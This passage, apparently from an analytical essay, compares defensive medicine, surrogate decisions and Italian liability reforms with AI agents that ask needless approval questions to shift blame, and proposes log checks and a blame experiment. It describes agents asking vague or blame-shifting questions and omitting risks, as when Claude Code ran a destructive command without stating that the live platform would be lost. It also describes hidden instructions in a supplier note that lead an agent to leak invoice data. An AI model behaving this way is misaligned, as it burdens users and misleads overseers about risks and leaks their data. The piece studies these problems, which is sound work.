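Doctors also have reasons for caution unrelated to penalties. In a Danish focus group, two family doctors agreed that they would rather play it safe because overlooking a serious illness would be terrible for the patient, and one added that complaints had nothing to do with it. Baungaard, Skovvang and colleagues (2022) point out in *How defensive medicine is defined in European medical literature* that European researchers often use the term "defensive medicine" even though most European countries compensate patients without requiring proof of fault. There is no comparable evidence that an AI agent worries about the person it works for, so one shouldn't assume that its needless questions come from concern.

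Two features of doctors' behaviour may apply more easily to AI agents. In the studies Lorenc and colleagues reviewed, few clinicians mentioned a lawsuit or complaint against themselves, and much of their fear seems to have come from stories about other people. A model that learned from human writing could absorb the same caution without ever being penalised, as the imitation reading suggests. And if Waxman and colleagues are right about emergency doctors, cautious habits can continue after the legal risk has fallen. Similarly, the scores that shaped an agent in training no longer apply once it is deployed. An agent that keeps asking after the engineer has accepted all liability may therefore still have learned to ask because of how its trainers assigned blame.

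### "Do you want everything done?"

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer is unconscious in hospital and her organs are failing. If her heart stops, staff could try to restart it with chest compressions and electric shocks, but her doctor is sure this would not help. The doctor asks her son, "Do you want everything done?"

The son can't give a useful answer, because he doesn't know that resuscitation would fail. The word "everything" even suggests that it might save her. If he says yes, the staff must either carry out a violent and useless procedure or go back on the offer. If he says no, he may believe for years that he chose to let his mother die. Either way, a medical judgement that was the doctor's to make now looks like the son's decision.

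This question is defensive under the definition used for agents, whatever the doctor's motive. The doctor might ask it out of fear of a lawsuit, respect for the family, or habit, or because the truth is hard to say aloud.

It also displaces the question of what his mother would have wanted, which the son is better able to answer. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) separates two things that doctors ask of a *surrogate* (a person who speaks for a patient who can't): reporting what the patient wanted and making a genuine decision. In the terms used for agents, a request for a report is an informative question if the answer could change the treatment, while a request for a decision is an authority question.

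*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a review of earlier research, found that surrogates incorrectly predicted which treatment patients would want at the end of life in one third of cases, even when the patients had chosen the surrogates themselves. According to the review, relying on surrogates might still benefit patients or families in ways that don't depend on accuracy. A patient may simply want her son to speak for her, much as a company may want its own engineer to approve its expenses.

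Making health decisions for others can hurt the person deciding. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, examined 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates. According to Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*, at least a third of the surrogates suffered emotionally from deciding. They most often reported stress, guilt, and doubt about whether they had decided correctly. HealthDay adds that these effects often lasted months and sometimes years.

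Nine of the studies also found benefits, such as the satisfaction of having helped the patient. The most commonly reported source of relief was knowing which treatment fitted the patient's wishes. That is a reason to ask families about those wishes before asking them to decide, or perhaps instead of asking them to decide.

The review covers many kinds of treatment decision, so it is less informative about "Do you want everything done?" A parent's last illness is also distressing whoever makes the decisions, so it is hard to tell how much of the suffering came from having to decide. And the evidence of lasting distress doesn't apply to most of what agents do, because a decision about something like a folder of backups would cause few people lasting distress.

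### Informed assent and the right to object

Daniel Sulmasy, a medical ethicist at the University of Chicago, responded to Wendler and Rid's findings by urging doctors to take a more active part in these decisions. He told American Medical News (2011) that they should not shy away from making recommendations.

Randall Curtis, a physician, and Robert Burt, a law professor, had proposed a way of doing this in 2007, which they called *informed assent*. The doctor explains that resuscitation would not help and recommends against it. The family may object, but they don't have to make the decision. In the example, the doctor might tell the son, "Her heart is likely to stop in the next few days. Trying to restart it would not work, so I recommend keeping her comfortable instead. If you see it differently, please tell me."

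One objection is that this takes away a choice that belongs to the family. A frightened son may feel unable to contradict a doctor, who may then mistake his silence for agreement. "It would not help" can also hide a judgement about what counts as help. If resuscitation had a 3% chance of giving the woman another week, families might disagree about whether the week was worth having, and medical training doesn't show who is right.

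The reply is that the family never had a real choice if resuscitation can't work. Offering it makes them feel responsible for an outcome they can't change. Informed assent still lets them object, ask for a second opinion, or tell the doctor something about the patient that changes the recommendation. This seems right when the doctor is sure the treatment would fail. It is much less convincing in the 3% case, where the doctor should explain the odds and find out what the patient would have thought of them.

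Some of an agent's questions could take the same form. If the engineer knows neither of the two tools for copying the data, the agent can say, "I'm using the faster tool, and I'll check every table afterwards. Tell me if you'd rather I didn't." The agent then makes the technical judgement, and the engineer can still object. The agent can also recommend whether to spend the $200 a month on a bigger disk, but it should wait for approval before spending it.

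Informed assent also requires a complete explanation. Alexey Grigorev's silence meant very little, because Claude Code hadn't told him that its command would destroy the live course platform. Even with a good explanation, silence isn't enough before an irreversible deletion, because the engineer may be asleep when the agent's message arrives, unlike the son, who is in the room and has heard the doctor.

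## Public administration: surveys and legal reforms on officials who avoid deciding

An Italian public body can now protect its officials from paying for a costly mistake by first asking the Court of Auditors about the plan, even if the Court never replies. This rule is part of a reform meant to help officials who put off decisions because they fear personal liability. Surveys suggest that this fear is real, though it may affect fewer decisions than officials believe. In one survey, asking for an opinion was by far the most popular way to avoid risk.

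### Asking as a way to avoid blame

Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians therefore care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. They keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass difficult decisions to others or join whichever side is winning, even when another choice would be better policy.

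Many officials face a similar imbalance, even though they don't face voters. An official who signs the contract for a flood barrier gets little credit if it works, and may face an inquiry if the contract is found unlawful. If the barrier is a year late because the official hesitated, it is much harder to say whose fault that was.

Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game* (2011) applied the theory to government organisations. Hood distinguished three methods of avoiding blame: managing how an event looks, arranging for someone else to be responsible, and working in ways that make blame less likely, such as following a protocol or deciding as a group. Asking a question can serve as either of the last two.

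An official can avoid deciding by referring a file to a superior. Hajnal (2005), in *Bureaucratic incapacity in transition democracies*, proposed that managers in Hungary's central government avoided decisions by passing them further and further up the hierarchy, and that this was an important source of poor performance. The paper was a preliminary case study, so it can't show how common the practice was.

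An official can also request a legal opinion, or consult someone after making up their mind. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) describes managers who have already decided what to do but hire a consulting firm so it can take the blame if the plan fails. The firm's advice has no value under the value-of-information formula because it won't change the decision.

Referrals and legal opinions are harder to judge, because a superior may have the authority to decide and a lawyer may know the answer. Hood argued that officials can sometimes deflect blame and work better at the same time. A director who appoints an advisory board after a failure gives away some responsibility, but may also get good advice.

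### What German managers admit

Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a defensive decision as one in which a manager picks an option that protects the manager instead of the one that is best for the organisation. They asked the managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component".

The managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions each. About 80% admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive. Defensive decisions occurred at every level of the hierarchy.

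The researchers think these figures are too low, because managers may have been reluctant to admit such decisions. Superiors also had to forward the invitation to their subordinates, and those who feared the results may not have. But the question opened with the statement that defensive decisions were frequent, which may have encouraged managers to report some. Managers frustrated by a defensive culture may also have been keener to take part.

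Some of the decisions had little to do with blame. One manager kept a bad IT supplier because nobody made the effort to find another. Of the 298 relevant examples that managers gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager avoided a confrontation by not moving a senior colleague who was harming the team, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Unlike doctors, most of the managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason for defensive decisions.

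The factor in the survey most closely related to defensive decisions was how a manager's team responded to failure. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team treated errors as something to learn from rather than first looking for the person responsible. The correlation was −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between managers. Managers who spoke up more to their superiors also reported slightly fewer defensive decisions. The survey can't show what caused what, and managers who often make defensive decisions may justify them by describing their team as harsh.

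When asked in the survey why people decide defensively, 14% of the managers who gave a relevant answer pointed to politics. But managers whose work was directly influenced by local politicians reported no more defensive decisions than the others. The researchers suggest that managers were using politics as a scapegoat.

A newer experiment, *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), tested the role of the team more directly by giving scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when the team was an unsafe place to admit mistakes and its leader also lacked "authenticity", roughly humility and openness. A leader with these qualities made up for an unsafe team. The paper's first estimate is that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue.

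UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) objects that the study's abstract makes a causal claim, while its hypotheses seem to be about correlation. An experiment can support a causal claim, but this claim is about what managers say they would do in an imagined situation.

Neither study counted how often the defensive option was to ask somebody. A survey in Italy did include a choice of that kind.

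### An opinion that nobody had to request

In April 2020, Stefano Battini and Francesco Decarolis began surveying Italian officials who run public procurement, such as contracts for roads or supplies. Of the 1,443 officials they contacted, 538 replied. The survey, reported in *Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva* (2020), described four situations, each with a defensive option, a non-defensive option and "don't know".

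In one situation, a losing bidder had challenged the award of a contract, and officials had to say whether they would wait for the final court ruling. Two others were about when to introduce a new procedure and when to evaluate bids. In all three, 75–87% of officials chose the non-defensive option, and typically 10–20% chose the defensive one.

In the fourth situation, about 80% of officials chose to ask the national anti-corruption authority for an opinion that the law did not require.

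This is the best evidence here that people who want to protect themselves like to do so by asking. But the researchers decided which option to count as defensive, and asking the authority may often be sensible. At least three-quarters of the officials found procurement law extremely complex, and the authority knows it well, so most of those who asked may just have wanted the answer.

Most of the respondents had taken procurement courses at Italy's national school of administration, and those who had were more likely to request the opinion than those who had not. This counts against the explanation that officials asked mainly because they didn't know the law, unless the courses taught them to consult the authority or attracted people who were already cautious.

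Later in the survey, after the researchers had defined defensive administration, officials put it at 30–50% of decisions, both their own and their organisation's. This is far higher than the scenarios indicate, except for the one about the opinion. The scenarios came before any mention of defensive behaviour, so they were less likely to prompt a particular answer. But choosing the bold option in a questionnaire takes little courage, so the scenarios may understate how often officials decide defensively.

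Battini and Decarolis's *Defensive Administration* had also looked at what officials did, studying the insurance they buy against personal liability and the time public works contracts take to pass from one stage to the next. In their later summary, the insurance market was growing fast, but contracts moved only modestly more slowly where the Court of Auditors convicted officials more often. This correlation may not reflect fear of liability, because places with more convictions may also have worse-run offices. If it does, the effect on speed is much smaller than officials' own accounts suggest, as in medicine.

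### Personal liability and the "fear of signing"

Italians call officials' reluctance to decide *paura della firma*, the fear of signing. *Burocrazia difensiva* (Battaglia, Battini and colleagues, 2021) traces the worry behind it to the French constitution of 1799, which barred prosecuting government agents for their official acts unless the Council of State agreed.

Italy, by contrast, narrowed officials' liability. Under a 1923 law, officials had to repay money the state lost through their negligence. The Court of Auditors, which also checks public spending, tries these cases. In 1996, parliament limited liability to losses that officials caused intentionally or through *gross negligence*, meaning serious carelessness, and barred the court from reviewing the merits of their discretionary choices.

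In July 2020, during the pandemic, the government went further and temporarily made officials liable for their actions only if they had deliberately caused the loss. This reversed the usual incentive to delay, because the new limit did not cover losses from omission or inertia. An official could still have to pay for carelessly leaving a good contract unsigned, but not for carelessly signing a bad one.

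A case about stolen money exposed a problem with the limit. Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza n. 132* (2024), a judgment of Italy's Constitutional Court, describes prosecutors' allegations that a cashier in the Carabinieri, one of Italy's police forces, cashed 78 unauthorised cheques between 2010 and 2021 and kept about €2.4 million. Each cheque needed two signatures, and the prosecutors alleged that other officers had added the second "on trust", without checking whether the payments were proper.

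The second signature is much like the engineer's "yes" to "Shall I proceed?" It made the cheques look reviewed when nobody had reviewed them. Despite it, the prosecutors claimed the whole loss from the cashier, and claimed shares from the other officers only as a fallback. But nine of the cheques dated from after the 2020 limit took effect. An officer who had carelessly signed those owed nothing for doing so, but was still liable for any careless failure to inspect the accounts.

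The judges hearing the case asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the limit. They argued that it covered far more than the decisions officials had been afraid to make. It would protect an employee who broke a hospital machine through gross negligence, or a surgeon who left gauze inside a patient. They added that officials might conclude care no longer mattered, since they wouldn't have to pay for the damage.

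The Constitutional Court upheld the limit in July 2024. Its own summary, *Comunicato del 16 luglio 2024* (Corte costituzionale, 2024), explains that the law has to deter officials from harming the public without making action so risky that they avoid it. The Court found the temporary limit reasonable because the economy urgently needed help after the pandemic, and later because Italy had to carry out its recovery plan, a programme of investment and reform. It said a permanent limit would be unacceptable because nothing would then discourage extreme carelessness. However, parliament could permanently protect a small group of officials, or a particular activity, if the risk was high enough to discourage action systematically. The Court also urged parliament to reform the whole system.

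### Protection for those who ask

The January 2026 reform restored liability for gross negligence after five years, but defined gross negligence more narrowly. The Italian fire service's guide, Vigili del Fuoco's *Strumenti per la governance pubblica* (2026), describes the narrower definition as giving officials more certainty. The official text, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (2026), lists a manifest breach of the law and a distortion of the facts among the forms of gross negligence. It also caps what an official has to pay at 30% of the loss or twice their gross annual pay, whichever is lower.

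Suppose an official who earns €50,000 a year causes a loss of €1 million through gross negligence. The table shows the most the official could owe under each set of rules.

| Rules | Loss from an action | Loss from a failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2020 | €1 million | €1 million |
| July 2020 limit | Nothing | €1 million |
| January 2026 law | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| January 2026 law, if the action followed an opinion of the Court of Auditors | Nothing | Does not apply |

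The last row comes from Article 2. Ministries, regions, municipalities and some other public bodies can ask the Court of Auditors for an opinion on public accounting. If an official then follows the opinion, the law rules out gross negligence "in every case". Article 1 has a similar rule for officials who rely on the opinions of other competent authorities. An official who causes a loss intentionally is still liable.

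The Court has 30 days to answer. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having agreed with any solution the public body proposed, for the purpose of ruling out gross negligence. If the body proposed none, the law treats the silence as a no.

Under this law, asking can remove liability even without a reply. A reply from the Court may well be informative, because its judges know the rules better than most officials do. If the Court stays silent, the official learns almost nothing, unless the Court read the request and saw no problem. The official then carries out the original plan, and the main effect of the question is to remove the risk of having to pay. That fits the definition of a defensive question, even if the official asked in good faith.

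The rule has some safeguards. A public body has to propose a specific solution to benefit from silence, so the equivalent of "Shall I proceed?" would not be enough. It can ask about a concrete case only if the case falls under the recovery plan or a related investment plan and involves at least €1 million. It can't ask once a prosecutor has formally notified someone of a possible claim over the same facts. The deadline also keeps the question from delaying a project indefinitely.

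However, Article 2 does not expressly require the public body to disclose everything relevant. If a request leaves out an awkward fact, the Court could agree to a plan it would otherwise have rejected, and that agreement could protect the official. Deliberate concealment might count as intentional wrongdoing, and distorting the facts is normally gross negligence. Judges may have to decide whether an opinion based on an incomplete account still gives protection.

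Some invented numbers show how the rule could encourage needless questions. Suppose an official has a 3% chance of making a grossly negligent mistake that would lose €1 million, and that asking the Court would lower the chance to 2%. Asking would save the public €10,000 on average. If waiting for the answer delays the project by a month and costs the public €50,000, the official shouldn't ask. But asking cuts the official's own expected payment from €3,000 to zero, and the official doesn't pay for the delay.

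Article 4 partly corrects this. Officials responsible for recovery-plan procedures can be fined between €150 and two years' pay if, through their own fault, a procedure overruns its time limit by more than 10%. If the schedule leaves enough time, an official can still ask, and most public work isn't part of the recovery plan.

The law also presumes that an elected politician acted in good faith if the responsible technical or administrative officials proposed, endorsed or signed the measure and nobody gave a formal opinion against it. A mayor can therefore rely on the signature of an official who is relying on the Court's opinion or its silence, and possibly nobody will have to pay if the project fails.

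### Speed and accountability

There seems to be no good evidence that the 2020 limit or the 2026 law made officials decide faster. Comparing contracts before and after July 2020 would not isolate the limit's effect, because the same decree simplified administrative procedures and the pandemic caused disruption at the same time. Battini and Decarolis's earlier finding suggests that any gain from reducing liability might be modest. The 2026 law is too recent for there to be much evidence about its effects on large projects.

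In *Relazione del Procuratore regionale*, Rebecchi (2026), a regional prosecutor at the Court of Auditors, reports that the law has already changed whether prosecutors can seek damages in court cases and how much they can seek. This confirms that officials face less liability but doesn't show whether they have become more willing to make decisions.

Several critics think the law weakens accountability. Rivosecchi (2026) considers liability for gross negligence essential to protecting public money and good administration, and warns that the reform could upset the balance between the Court's auditing and judicial roles. Colombini (2026) argues that the reform turns the Court's advisory role into consultancy. In *La riforma della Corte dei conti e della responsabilità amministrativa. Profili critici*, Foà (2026) asks whether a judge now has to help run the administration.

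This last concern is similar to the problem with approval requests. A court that has approved a plan, even by silence, will find it hard to judge the plan impartially if it goes wrong. And if public bodies send the Court many requests as a precaution, its judges will have less time for each and will miss more deadlines. Silence would then protect more officials and convey even less information.

Sucameli's *La riforma della Corte dei conti tra passato ed attualità* is harsher, and describes the fear of signing and the recovery of efficiency as rhetoric that hides the law's dangers. Sucameli is a judge at the Court of Auditors and so has a professional interest in its powers, but the surveys give this criticism some support, because officials seem to overstate how much fear affects them, or at least to report more fear than their choices in specific situations show.

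The critics' main worry is also unproven. Officials may be careful because they want their projects to succeed or their colleagues to respect them, and a payment of twice a year's salary would still hurt. Researchers could learn more by tracking how many requests the Court receives, how many it leaves unanswered, and how often the public body changes its plan after a reply. If requests rose sharply but plans rarely changed, the rule would mostly be producing defensive questions.

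### Errors, delays and agents

Italy's reforms show how hard it is to fix one bad incentive without creating another. Officials who can face heavy penalties for a visible error, but seldom for a delay, have a reason to refer decisions to someone else. Training could accidentally give AI agents the same reason, because simulated users reply at once. Unless the developer adds a penalty for waiting, the agent won't learn that a real engineer may take hours to answer.

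Removing the penalty for mistakes would be a crude remedy. An agent trained under something like the 2020 limit would face no penalty for carelessly deleting the backups but could face a large one for leaving the migration unfinished. It would probably ask fewer questions, and there would be more incidents like the one at PocketOS. Forgiving mistakes only when someone had approved the action, much as Article 2 does, would bring back the incentive to ask needlessly.

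Artinger and colleagues suggest rewarding managers for how well they decide, because managers can't control outcomes. Judging how well a decision was made may be easier with agents, because a log can show what the agent knew when it asked a question, what it told the user, and whether it used the answer.

The comparison is limited because the German managers protected themselves mostly by avoiding conflict or giving in to superiors, and legal liability was a minor concern. If agents have learned that habit from human writing, they might ask too few questions. For instance, an agent might go along with an engineer's bad plan instead of asking whether the engineer knows what it would delete.

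## Telling an informative question from a defensive one

Someone reading an agent's log can check whether a question was useful and whether the decision belonged to the person who answered, but not whether the agent asked in order to shift responsibility. Testing that would take an experiment that keeps the task the same and changes only who will be blamed, and nobody seems to have run one.

### Four checks on a transcript

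The most direct test is to check whether any plausible answer would have changed what the agent did. An investigator can return the agent to the moment before the reply, give it different answers, and see what it does. The answers have to be plausible because almost any agent stops when told "no", so "Shall I proceed?" would pass the test even if the engineer would never have said no. The investigator therefore has to guess what the person might have said. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, a solver removed most of the guesswork, but few jobs can be written as equations. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, counts a similar failure, in which a question sounds natural but doesn't help distinguish between the things the user might want.

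Another check is whether the agent could have found the answer itself. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with details removed, flags a question as unnecessary if the task description already answers it. That is easy to judge. It is harder when the answer was in one of 400 files, because the investigator knows where it was and the agent didn't. Wang and colleagues give a formula for this situation. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is in the records at all, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

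$$\frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 21% on the second and 14% on the third. An agent may be right to ask after two failures, even if a third search would have worked. In the same model, an agent can keep searching while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, so a question that proves unnecessary may still have been worth asking.

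The investigator should also check whether the person knew more than the agent or had the right to decide. Logs seldom show what a person knew, so the investigator may have to ask the person. The right to decide is easier to check if someone wrote it down. Baum and colleagues recommend that whoever deploys an agent specify its purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. Without such a document, the investigator has to work out what the person's job entitles them to decide. This can excuse too many of the agent's questions, because almost anything on a company's server could be called the engineer's decision.

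The easiest check is whether the agent gave its recommendation, reasons and risks, or only asked for approval. It is also the easiest to get around. For example, Claude Code gave Alexey Grigorev a reason for running its destroy command but left out the main risk. The check also doesn't suit every question, since a good factual question may not need a recommendation.

A single question can also look reasonable when the overall pattern isn't. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that declines meetings for a professor. Each refusal makes sense, but over a week most of the declined meetings are with students. Similarly, if an agent asks before every deletion and guesses about everything else, no single question will show that habit.

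### Three exchanges from the database migration

In one log, the agent has found no program that reads the old backups. It asks the engineer, "Does anyone in finance still open the 2023 order files by hand?" The engineer says they do, every quarter, and the agent keeps the files.

In another case, the engineer has told the agent that they joined last month. The company's record-keeping rules are in a shared folder that the agent can read but hasn't opened. The agent writes, "To make sure we're aligned on data retention, do you have any concerns before I continue?" The engineer has none, and the agent deletes the backups.

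In the hard case, an engineer has told the agent, "Check with me before you delete anything." The agent has asked 12 times, and the engineer has said yes within seconds each time. It then writes, "May I delete the old backups? I recommend it, because the live database has the same orders and no rule requires us to keep the backups. But if the live copy is damaged, I won't be able to restore it." The engineer says yes again.

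| | Order files | Retention concerns | Thirteenth request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a plausible answer change the action? | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |
| Could the agent have found the answer itself? | No | Yes | No, it needs permission |
| Does the engineer know more, or have the right to decide? | Knows more | Knows less, and the question doesn't mention the deletion | Has the right to decide |
| Does the agent give its recommendation, reasons and risks? | No, but it doesn't need to | No | Yes |

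The question about retention concerns is defensive, although it may sound the most careful of the three. The thirteenth request is an authority question, because the engineer had reserved the decision and received the information needed to make it. It looks defensive because the engineer was almost certain to say yes and knew less about the backups than the agent did. An investigator who checked only whether the answer could change the action would wrongly classify it as defensive.

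Without the engineer's instruction, the verdict would depend on whether permanent deletions are normally the engineer's decision, as they probably are for company records. The 12 earlier requests may still have done harm by getting the engineer used to saying yes. If they were about temporary files, the agent should have asked once for a rule covering all of them.

### An experiment on blame

These checks can show that the question about retention was defensive in its effect, but not why the agent asked it. The agent may have been avoiding blame, following a habit, or overlooking the shared folder, and the log would look the same in each case. To find out whether responsibility affected the agent's decision to ask, an experimenter has to vary responsibility and keep everything else the same.

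The migration would work as the task. The brief would say that nobody had needed such backups in nine out of ten earlier migrations, and that the decision about old files is the agent's, so that it has no need to ask for permission. In half of the runs, the engineer would say that they know which files the auditors need. In the other half, they would say that they joined last month and know nothing about the old files. The agent could delete the backups, keep them or ask. The brief would also contain one of four statements:

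| Condition | What the brief says will happen if a needed file is lost |
|---|---|
| Approval protects the agent | The review will count it as the agent's error unless a person approved the deletion |
| Approval doesn't protect the agent | The review will count it as the agent's error even if a person approved the deletion |
| The engineer is responsible | The review will count it as the engineer's error even if the agent never asked |
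| Nobody is blamed | The review will record the file's size and the date of the deletion |

The most important comparison is between the two conditions in which the agent is responsible. Both mention the agent's error and a person's approval, but asking can shift the blame in only one of them. Just comparing a brief that mentions blame with one that doesn't would be misleading, because small changes in wording can have large effects. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) described the same litigation hold (a legal duty to preserve records) either as an explicit warning or as a plain fact. DeepSeek-v4-pro held back from the critical action every time it was given the warning and never when it was given the plain fact. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time with the warning and 48% with the plain fact. The test covered only seven cases, and only DeepSeek's difference was statistically clear.

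Wording can also change how a model holds back. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), Anthropic's Fable tended to escalate to a human and then stop when its task was impossible. When the prompt said to stop if the tests were flawed, Fable more often stopped without escalating, although it could still have escalated. The experimenter should therefore word each statement in several ways and use dozens of different tasks.

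The main measure would be how often the agent asks the new engineer, who can't improve the result. The experimenter should also count how often the agent keeps the backups, since a cautious agent could avoid blame that way without asking. Raters who don't know which condition each question came from could judge whether it explained the deletion.

| Why the agent asks | Does it ask the new engineer more when approval protects it? | Does it ask less when the engineer is responsible? | Whom does it ask? |
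|---|---|---|---|
| It needs the answer | No | No | Mostly the informed engineer |
| It has a habit of asking before deletions | No | No | Both about equally |
| It wants to shift responsibility | Yes | Yes | Both, if approval protects it |

The effect could be small. Okada and colleagues found a faint bias in how agents shared credit and blame, and only agents that had taken the greater risk accepted noticeably less blame than credit. Detecting a rise in asking from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 runs per condition, and detecting one to 55% would take almost 1,600. The test also needs a task on which the agent asks sometimes but not always, or there is no room for a difference.

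A model's fixed habits are easy to mistake for self-protection. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) had AI agents pass work along a chain and say where an error had entered. When a document was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link 95% of the time. It gave nearly the same answer whatever had happened, and the paper tested and rejected the explanation that the model was trying to clear itself.

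If the agent asked more when approval protected it, that would probably be because responsibility affects its questions. But it might instead have read "unless a person approved" as a hint that the company wanted approval. The experiment also couldn't distinguish an agent that reasons about blame from one that imitates people who do. A null result would be harder to interpret. The agent may not believe that a review matters to it, or it may have learned to ask because its trainers forgave approved mistakes, and so might ask just as often regardless of the brief.

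### Charging for each question

A developer can discourage questions by subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's reward for each one. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 9-billion-parameter model in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*. One trivia question was how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could mean the men's team or the women's. The reward was the accuracy of the final answer, from 0 to 100, minus a penalty for each clarifying question and each word of the answer. The prompt included both penalties. As the penalty per question rose from 0 to 2 to 20, the share of conversations in which the trained model asked a clarifying question fell from 55% to 43% to 18%.

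The penalty for asking reduced the number of questions, but the model often dropped the wrong ones. Berant and colleagues worked out which questions were worth asking at each penalty. When the penalty rose from 0 to 20, only 49% of the model's changes on trivia questions were ones the best strategy would have made, compared with 58% on questions about financial documents.

Telling a model about a penalty for asking questions, without training it, may not make it ask less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 50% when the penalty was highest. The newer Gemini 3 Flash did ask less as the penalty rose, dropping from 34% to 22%.

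### The same standard for approved mistakes

Instead of charging for questions, a developer can penalise a bad deletion equally whether or not someone approved it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule of this kind for a junior AI agent that can hand work to a more capable one. A mistake costs $L$ whoever makes it, and handing over the work costs $\gamma$. If the junior agent has finished its own work and is right with probability $b$, and the senior is right with probability $r$, the junior should hand over when

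$$b < r - \frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

In the database example, the penalty is 100 for a mistake and 2 for a question, and the agent is 90% sure. It should ask an engineer who is right 99% of the time, because its confidence is below the 97% threshold. It shouldn't ask the new engineer, who is right 90% of the time, because the threshold is then 88%. The simpler escalation rule ignored the human's mistakes, so it had the agent ask both engineers.

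The case for this remedy is so far only theoretical. The agent would also need to know roughly how reliable the person is, and graders would have to make an exception for risks that a well-informed user chose to take.

### Completed staff work

Developers could also require a recommendation with every question. The US Army had a similar rule for staff officers. Lerch (1942), in *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, told them to bring their commander a finished proposal that needed only approval or rejection. Even a rough draft must not become "an excuse for shifting to the chief the burden of formulating the action". Lerch observed that inexperienced officers more often feel the impulse to ask the chief what to do when a problem is difficult.

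Under this doctrine, an agent couldn't ask "Shall I proceed?" without first working out what it proposed to do. But the doctrine is too strict for agents. It forbids officers to consult the chief about details, which would rule out the question about the order files, even though the engineer knew the answer and the agent couldn't find it. It also discourages explanation, since the ideal result is a document the chief can sign without any accompanying comment. A chief who signs such documents all day is much like a user who approves one command after another.

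Lerch's final test is whether the officer, if they were the chief, would sign the paper and stake their professional reputation on it. An agent has no career to lose, but a similar test is whether it would recommend the same action if the user's approval did not reduce its penalty. If it would not, it is relying on the user to bear the risk.

The memo is advice and cites no evidence that the doctrine works. A version for agents could require them to give a recommendation, their reasons and the main risk, except when they ask a plain question of fact. This would make approvals better informed, but it might also make users more inclined to agree. People in the drone experiment seldom rejected the only option the system offered.

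### Screens that show consequences

An agent that writes its own approval requests can leave out an awkward fact, but the software around it can supply that fact. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested a screen that does this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026.

In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name.

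The new screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. It also shows, just above the buttons, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. This information comes from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account, and the user judges whether the action breaks the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

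| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

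People approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the new screen as with the short description. Most of that improvement came from showing the facts at all. After statistical adjustment, the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. The 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organising the facts may have made no difference.

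The new screen didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 out of 30 of these whether they saw the new screen or the full log. Grigorev's platform was destroyed through a similar chain, which began when the agent unpacked an old folder.

Real users also see dangerous requests much less often than these volunteers did, so their attention would probably fade. The screen can warn people only about what its monitoring software detects. In a separate test, that software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and couldn't classify the other six.

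When the same software blocked actions without asking anyone, the number of runs in which one agent carried out a violation fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. For violations that software can recognise, blocking seems better than asking, and it lets people concentrate on the unclear cases.

Hossain and colleagues didn't measure blame. A clearer screen would make it fairer to hold users responsible for what they approve, but it could also bring more blame on those who click through without reading, since the log would record that they had been told.

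### Suppressed and disguised questions

Penalising questions may stop agents from asking the ones they need to ask, which could do a lot of damage. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, an unworkable plan has a loss of 1. The best model's first plans had an average loss of 0.03 when it knew every fact from the start, and 0.60 when it had to ask.

Asking less doesn't make the remaining questions better. When Li and colleagues removed their bonus for asking at the right time, the model asked far less often, and the share of its questions that failed roughly doubled. It often answered its own question without waiting for the user, or restated the request. A tight limit can also remove the benefit of asking. With a limit of two questions per task, Deng and colleagues' agent succeeded no more often than with no questions, while higher limits raised its success rate from about 15% to over 21%.

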